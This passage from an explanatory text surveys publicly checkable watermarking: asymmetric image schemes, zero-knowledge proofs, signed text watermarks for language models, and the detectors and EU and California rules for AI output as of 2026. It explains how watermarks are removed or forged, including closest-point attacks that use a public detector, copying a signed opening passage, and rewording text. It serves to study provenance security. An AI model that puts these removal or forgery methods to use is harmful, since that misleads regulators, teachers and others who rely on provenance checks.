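Furon and Duhamel (1999) made a different property public, the shape of the watermark's frequency spectrum. They shuffled the picture's values, which flattens their frequency spectrum like that of white noise, and added secret noise filtered so that its spectrum had a known shape. The public key consists of the shuffling order and that shape, which are all the detector needs. Many noise patterns share the shape, so the key does not help a pirate find the secret pattern. In *Robustness of asymmetric watermarking technique*, Furon and Duhamel (2000) reported that their scheme was as robust as the secret-key version,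 but acknowledged that malicious attacks could confuse the detector.

The pirate can defeat the detector without knowing the secret pattern. In the 12.5-megapixel photograph, the products of all the pairs add up to about 25 million. Moving one pixel one step in the right direction lowers this total by its partner's distance from the average, typically 40. After about 625,000 such changes, or one pixel in twenty, the detector reads 0, although the owner had altered every pixel by 2. The pirate can attack Furon and Duhamel's early scheme by shuffling the values, flattening the spectrum and shuffling them back. Miller, in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, calls these *closest-point attacks*, because the attacker uses the detector to find the nearest picture that it does not flag. The paired scheme also allows forgery, since anyone who knows the pairs can make up signs and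 mark a picture.

Miller concluded that separate keys are not enough. A detector is safe to publish only if the nearest unmarked picture is unacceptably far from the original, or if finding it takes an infeasible amount of computing. He could imagine such a detector but did not know of one. In his sketch, the detector's score forms a hilly landscape where every peak and most valleys are above the detection threshold. The owner marks a picture by climbing to a nearby peak. A pirate who walks downhill to remove the mark will probably get stuck in a valley that still counts as marked.

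### Proving a mark without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scott Craver applied the idea to watermarks in 1999. The owner marks a picture with an ordinary secret pattern. She then shuffles the marked picture and the pattern in the same secret order and publishes both shuffled versions, so anyone can find the shuffled pattern in the shuffled picture. She still has to prove that the shuffled picture is the real one in a different order, without revealing the order:

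1. She shuffles the real picture in a new random way and commits to the result, so that she can't change it later.
2. The verifier flips a coin.
3. On heads, she shows how to get from the real picture to the new version. On tails, she shows how to get from the new version to the published one.

A cheat can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so she has a 50% chance of failing each round and about a one in a million chance of passing 20 in a row. An honest owner reveals only half of the route in any round, which is not enough to work out the secret order. Unusual pixels can reveal this order, however. If the picture has only one pure white pixel, anyone can follow it through the shuffle. The owner therefore has to even out such values first, but too much evening out destroys the mark.

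*Security analysis of public key watermarking schemes* (2001), by Craver and Stefan Katzenbeisser, adapts the pirate's trick of inventing a mark for somebody else's picture to protect the owner. The owner invents marks for her own picture, publishes them alongside the real one, and proves that one of them is hers without revealing which. A pirate who can't tell them apart has to remove them all, which seriously damages the picture.

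Hachez and Quisquater object that both methods need long exchanges with the owner, so nobody can check a picture without the owner's cooperation. A standard conversion turns a zero-knowledge proof into a signature that can be checked offline, but the signature is then kept alongside the picture, where anyone can remove it.

### A signature as the payload

Hachez and Quisquater also considered the reverse arrangement, in which an object's watermark carries a digital signature on that object. They expected this to prevent forgery but not removal.

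*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple publicly checkable watermark for pictures. The owner ignores the last binary digit of every colour value, signs the rest and writes the signature into the last digits. For a pixel with the values 39, 233 and 200, the owner signs 19, 116 and 100, the same values halved and rounded down. Overwriting the last digits doesn't change these halves, since 38 and 39 both give 19, so the signature still matches the marked picture. Anyone can halve the values, read the last digits and check the signature with the public key.

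The checker contains no secret, so publishing it doesn't help a forger. But ordinary compression invalidates the signature, and a pirate can overwrite the last digits without any visible change.

A sturdier version uses a neural network to summarise what the picture shows, signs the summary, and puts both the summary and signature into a robust watermark. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that this prevents forgery if nobody can make two different-looking pictures with matching summaries. They then tested whether existing networks meet this condition. One of the best scored 0.986 at telling altered copies from unrelated pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on the scale of 0 to 255 cut its score to 0.057, so it was nearly always wrong. A forger could use such an attack to move a genuine signature into a different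 picture.

### Signing text as the model writes it

The text scheme by Fairoze and colleagues signs a short passage and hides the signature in the words that follow:

1. The model writes an opening passage as usual, 16 characters long in the most compact tests.
2. The provider hashes the passage and signs the hash, which gives a signature of 328 bits.
3. It combines these bits with a second hash of the passage, using exclusive-or, so that they look random.
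4. The model writes the next 16 characters, and the software hashes them together with any earlier pieces. If the result is the bit it needs, it keeps them. If not, the model tries again, which takes two attempts on average.
5. The software repeats this until the text carries the whole signature.

The checker recomputes the hashes, recovers the signature and verifies it against the opening passage with the public key. The drafting method is the one Hopper and colleagues used to hide messages. Where the model has no real choice of words, the software can accept a wrong bit and rely on an error-correcting code to fix it. The code lengthens the payload to 360 bits and repairs up to two errors.

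One signature took about 1,000 tokens in the compact tests, and about 2,000 with 32-character pieces that carried two bits each. Fairoze and colleagues prevented the model from stopping before the signature was complete. The everyday answers of about 360 tokens that Milis and colleagues tested would be far too short to hold a signature.

Checking took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the paper's own implementation of Christ and colleagues' secret-key scheme. The checker needs no threshold, because a signature is either valid or not, and an accidental match is practically impossible.

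Edits easily break the scheme. One changed letter in the opening passage changes its hash and invalidates the signature. A change after that passage corrupts about half of the bits that follow, because each bit depends on all the pieces before it. In a long text with many signatures, the proof guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch of about 2,000 tokens survives.

The protection against forgery is also limited, because the signature covers only the opening passage. Using only public information, a forger can copy those 16 characters from a genuine answer, read off the bits that follow, and continue with his own text, redrafting each piece until it gives the same bit. Making each bit depend on the earlier pieces stops him from replacing pieces independently, but he can still redraft them in order. The result isn't a forgery under the proof's definition, since it shares a passage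 with a genuine text. The provider can sign a longer passage, but then a change anywhere in that passage invalidates the signature.

### Signatures that tolerate small edits

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) attributes this weakness to ordinary digital signatures, which fail to verify after any change, and calls for a signature that still verifies after small changes. Two months later, Lin, Shahabi and Song built one in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*.

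Some publicly checkable watermarking schemes sign a fingerprint of the text, called a *property-preserving hash*, which lets a checker tell whether another text is close to the original. A toy version works on seven bits, such as 0110100. The ones are at positions 2, 3 and 5, and combining these numbers with exclusive-or gives the fingerprint, 4. If somebody flips the sixth bit, the same calculation gives 2. The exclusive-or of 4 and 2 is 6, the position of the change, so the checker can flip that bit back. Real fingerprints can locate many changes and include an ordinary hash of the original. If a text has changed too much, the reconstruction is wrong, its hash doesn't match and the checker rejects the text.

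Anyone with the public key can check whether a text is marked and also recover the original text. If somebody changes Turing's birth year from 1912 to 1950 in a marked biography, the biography still passes as marked, but the checker can see that the model wrote 1912.

To make a watermark, the provider hides the signature of each block of text in the next block. Nothing signs the last block, so the guarantee against forgery doesn't cover its content. Lin, Shahabi and Song prove two versions secure, and only the one with a public key lets anyone check:

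| | Secret checking key | Public checking key |
|---|---|---|
| Edits it tolerates | A fixed share of substituted bits in each block | A share that shrinks towards zero as blocks grow, with no changes to the start of any block |
| Assumptions about the cryptography | Secure hashes and signatures, and the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise | Secure hashes and signatures, and a hash function that behaves as if it were perfectly random |
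| Assumption about the model | Every block contains plenty of randomness | Every short piece contains some randomness |

The public version tolerates very little editing. Suppose a block has a million bits, perhaps 60,000 tokens, and the scheme divides it into 7,800 pieces of 128 bits. If we ignore an unknown constant factor, the formula allows changes in about three of those pieces. Both versions handle only substitutions, and inserting one word shifts everything after it in the block. Lin, Shahabi and Song think signatures that tolerate small insertions and deletions are within reach. Their construction is theoretical and comes without an implementation, so they don't show how it performs on real text.

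### Forgery and removal with a public checker

A public checker is much less useful to a forger when the watermark uses a signature. If a statistical watermark has a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a forger can generate texts and submit them until one passes by accident, which takes about a thousand tries. Milis and colleagues note that a yes/no detector is enough for this. A text is so unlikely to match a signature by accident that no feasible number of tries will produce a match.

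Anyone removing the mark can still use the checker to learn when to stop editing, and the provider can't limit their queries because the checker runs on their own computer. Better cryptography can't prevent this, since a check open to everyone is open to whoever is editing the text. A designer can only try to increase the amount of editing needed to remove the mark.

Changing one word of the signed text can be enough to break its mark. *DHMark* (2026) spreads its mark more widely. It gives every candidate token a label that anyone can compute, and marks a text by making the labels agree with an authorised payload more often than they would by chance. Losing a few tokens should matter less, but an attacker may be able to use the public labels to find which tokens to replace, as they can with a public score for every token.

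A public detector may not help attackers much, because rewriting the text often removes a statistical mark without any detector. Milis and colleagues conclude that providers could publish a detector for half of the mark with limited downside. They also report that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

Pictures have the same problem. In their image paper, Fairoze and colleagues write that no known scheme resists removal when the attacker has the full detector. They hope this will change as detectors come closer to human vision. If a detector recognised every picture that looks like the original, an attacker could remove the mark only by visibly changing the picture. This would meet Miller's condition that the nearest unmarked picture be unacceptably far away.

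Until then, a publicly checkable mark is most useful to people who want to keep it, such as an author who wants to prove where a text came from. Fairoze and colleagues also suggest that a company could disown a text that lacks its mark. That defence is weak while marks are easy to remove, because somebody may have edited the mark out of a text the company's model wrote.

### Public keys that hide and public keys that reveal

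Public-key steganography also divides the secret in two, but it publishes the opposite half:

| | What the public key allows | What the private key allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key steganography | Hiding a message for the key's owner | Finding and reading the message |
| Publicly checkable watermark | Finding and verifying the mark | Making the mark |

A public watermark key has to let anyone detect the mark, whereas Bob's public key doesn't help the warden spot a message. Lin, Shahabi and Song use the term "public key steganography" for a component whose *decoding* key is public. That component would be useless to Alice and Bob, because a warden with the key could read every hidden message.

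## Who can check the watermarks on AI output today?

As of December 2026, anyone can check a picture or a sound clip from Google or OpenAI for a watermark, but only organisations approved by Anthropic or OpenAI can check text from Claude or ChatGPT. All of these watermarks depend on secrets that the companies keep. The companies also run the detectors, so they decide who can use them and how much the results reveal.

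| AI output | Mark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's text | Watermark (a version of SynthID-Text) | Approved organisations |
| ChatGPT's text in the EU | Watermark (textGrain) | Approved research institutions |
| Google's pictures, video and audio | Watermark (SynthID) | Anyone |
| OpenAI's pictures | Watermark (SynthID) and signed metadata | Anyone |
| OpenAI's audio | Watermark (SynthID) | Anyone |
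| Picture files made by Claude | Signed metadata | Anyone |

### Text from Claude

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic keeps the key secret. It did not explain how its version differs from Google's, so some details of the method may be private too.

The watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor the key contains anything about the user, their organisation or their chats, unlike the marker that Claude Code hid in its date line. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because a keyed mark can carry an account number that only someone with the key can read.

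Anthropic's detector is in a private preview, according to the company's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups from the EU can apply to use it. So can selected companies that must check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

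Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. On six older models, the mark may be missing if a developer changes certain settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is.

Even a correct detection doesn't show who wrote a text. If Claude translates a journalist's Polish article into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. If Claude corrects only the commas in a student's essay, there is almost nothing to detect. Anthropic gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate in either explanation, so readers can't judge how often its detector is wrong.

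### Text from ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, two months later in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), and it has released more figures. OpenAI applies textGrain to ChatGPT's text in the EU, and developers anywhere can turn it on for text they generate through OpenAI's API.

Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% chance each. The software makes several adjusted versions of these odds, such as 70–30 and 30–70, which average out to 50–50. It uses the key to select one version, and the model draws a word at random with those odds. A detector with the key can work out which word had the better odds at each point. In this example, that word appears 70% of the time in marked text and 50% of the time in unmarked text.

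OpenAI built textGrain to control the trade-off between detecting the watermark and keeping answers to the same prompt varied. Dathathri and colleagues had reported that SynthID-Text makes answers more alike. With textGrain, two people who get the same word probabilities can still get different words, because each draw is random. OpenAI plans to release the method as open-source software.

The mark is weak in short texts. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. After a quarter of the words were changed, it caught 17%. In another OpenAI test, with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, detection ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. OpenAI can strengthen the mark in languages where it is weak.

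Suppose a university checks 1,000 exam answers of about 200 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. At the reported rates, the detector catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. If the students who cheated change a quarter of the words, it catches only 17 and still wrongly flags 9, so ChatGPT didn't write about a third of the answers it flags.

The university could not check for the watermark today. OpenAI accepts applications for access from research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection or how people understand the results, and excludes other uses. Its research partners include Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, a co-author of *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. A developer who turns the watermark on needs separate approval to check for it.

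### Pictures, video and audio

Google also began by restricting its detector. Google's *SynthID Detector* introduced a portal in 2025 that accepted pictures, audio, video and text made with Google's AI tools and highlighted the parts most likely to carry a watermark. Testers got access first, and there was a waiting list for journalists and researchers. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* later required applicants to be working journalists or verification professionals with a corporate email address, and cited security reasons for its account rules.

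Google opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, the portal now recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Simons lists photos, video and audio, but not text, as files it can check.

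*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector's terms forbid bulk queries. This hinders attacks that need many detector results, but not those that need only a handful. Google deletes each upload once it returns the result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours.

OpenAI added SynthID to its pictures in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI's public checking tool accepts pictures, audio and PDF files but looks only for OpenAI's marks. If the tool finds nothing, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the picture may come from another company's model or have lost its mark through cropping or compression.

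IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for the news industry, wrote in June 2026 that fact-checkers had to upload a picture by hand to each provider's checker. Google's portal now replaces several of those uploads with one, but it covers only companies that use SynthID.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

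The Act leaves the details open, and *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must prove that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. According to the Commission, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for AI providers.

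Signatories "will make the detection solution available free of charge," but a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups never pay and have no limit on the number of requests.

A signatory can offer its detector as a public specification that lets others build one, a program to download, or an online service. The first two suit signatures but would expose the key of a watermark like SynthID-Text, so an online service is the practical choice for such watermarks.

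The general public must have access to the detector for any content it may see, except free-form text. Companies must watermark such text if it is longer than 200 tokens, but they may restrict its detectors "to the extent that they have a lower level of reliability and robustness". They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, fact-checkers and news media. OpenAI's published conditions look narrower, since a newsroom checking a suspicious article is not studying text provenance.

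The restriction must also be "limited in time until more reliable and robust detection mechanisms have emerged". The Code gives no date or error rate at which the restriction would have to end.

The Code justifies restricting text detectors by the risk of misleading results. Separately, companies must protect their detectors where "uncontrolled access to the detection solution may compromise the security" of the marks, and Bontcheva and colleagues encourage them to limit how many queries a user can make. Companies may also show which parts of a file carry a mark, but the Code suggests reserving such detail for some users so that it doesn't confuse the public. Reserving it for some users also helps security, since Milis and colleagues found that detailed scores help attackers far more than yes/no answers.

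Some of the Code's other rules protect people who have no access to a detector:

- Anyone who runs a check can download a signed record of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the content. A student whom a university accuses could ask for this record and confirm that it refers to her essay.
- A company may not keep or reuse what people submit, apart from minimal data for purposes such as preventing abuse.
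- A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises old marks. If it closes down, it must hand its detector to the authorities.
- Market surveillance authorities can request access to the marking system itself, which may let them check Anthropic's claim that its watermark carries no user identity.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a standard interface that passes a query to the right company's detector, add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector that other companies can join, or use a comparable solution of their own. Freshfields notes that the second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in pictures, video and audio, but the final text makes it one of several options.

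California's rules are narrower. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users to offer a free detection tool that shows any provenance data it finds in a file. The state postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). TechInformed reported in August that the duties cover pictures, video and audio but not text, so the law did not require anyone to offer a text detector when it took effect. It also reported that lawmakers were already considering changes.

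### Signed notes attached to files

A company can also record where a file came from without hiding anything in it. *Content Credentials* are signed notes in a file's metadata, the stored information about the file, such as its date. A note can record which tool made the file, when, and how it was edited afterwards. The notes follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which camera makers, news organisations and AI companies use.

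With C2PA credentials, an AI company signs a note about a file's origin together with a hash of the file. Anyone can verify the signature, and if a forger copies a genuine note to another picture, the hash no longer matches. Anthropic attaches these credentials to picture files that Claude makes and offers a free checker, but other C2PA programs can also read them.

The credential is easily lost because it is stored alongside the pixels, not in them. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and converting or uploading a file can strip the credential by accident. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence of where a picture came from.

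The EU Code generally requires both a signed note and a watermark for pictures, video and audio, because they fail in different ways. A screenshot of a ChatGPT picture loses the note but may keep the SynthID watermark, which Google's public portal can check for. When the note is intact, it gives far more detail than the watermark. Plain text has no metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. Word and PDF files can carry a signed note, but text copied out of them loses it.

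Signatures also depend on keeping the private key away from users. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do that, but if the model runs on a customer's computer, the signing key may have to be there too, and the customer could extract it. The Code makes an exception to its key-protection rule for such cases.

### Will public detectors undo text watermarks?

In July 2026, a month before Article 50 took effect, Goedecke argued in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that the EU's demands would be self-defeating. Unlike a picture, a sentence has very little detail that nobody sees, so a text watermark must either use odd characters or influence the choice of words. Find-and-replace removes odd characters, and another language model can reword the text. A free public detector would make removal easier, because people could keep changing a text until the detector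 found nothing. Goedecke also thought interoperability would force companies to publish their methods, even though text watermarks depend on "security-by-obscurity".

The last step is wrong for the watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI now use. Google had published SynthID-Text almost two years earlier, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* shows developers how to mark their own model's text and train a matching detector. Developers still can't check Claude's text, because they don't have Anthropic's key. Goedecke's illustration of SynthID-Text leaves out the key. He scores a token by adding its number to the numbers of the three tokens before it and taking the remainder after dividing by 5, so anyone who knew the rule could compute the score.

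Interoperability doesn't require companies to publish their keys either. A signpost only tells people which company to ask, and a shared interface passes the text to that company's server and returns the answer. (It does give more people a way to query the detector, which makes query limits harder to enforce.)

Goedecke was right about marks that use odd characters. His example, the marker in Claude Code, had no key, and any user could strip it out. He also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were putting such characters into ordinary answers, but both companies now say their text watermarks add no hidden characters.

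Goedecke was also right that rewording removes a keyed watermark. The small model that Milis and colleagues used usually removed it without a detector, and OpenAI's own figures show how much changing some of the words can weaken it. But he contrasts text with pictures too sharply, since Zhang and colleagues removed watermarks from pictures as well. The phrase "trivial to remove" also applies only to people who try to remove the watermark. Many people will paste an answer into an email unchanged, and the watermark will still be there if the answer is long enough and the model had some choice of words.

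A public detector matters less than expected, because rewording a text already removes its watermark effectively without one. In tests by Milis and colleagues, access to a detector's yes/no answers made rewording only somewhat more successful and hardly helped forgers. Companies that keep their text detectors private could therefore probably open them in this limited form without losing much security, provided they stopped people from testing texts in bulk.

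The better reason to restrict detectors is the one in the Code, that their results can mislead. A public detector with OpenAI's reported error rates would wrongly flag one in a hundred honest 200-token texts, and an employer or teacher might take the flag as proof. But restricting access doesn't make the detector more accurate. Fewer people see the results, and anyone wrongly flagged has to ask someone else to rerun the test.
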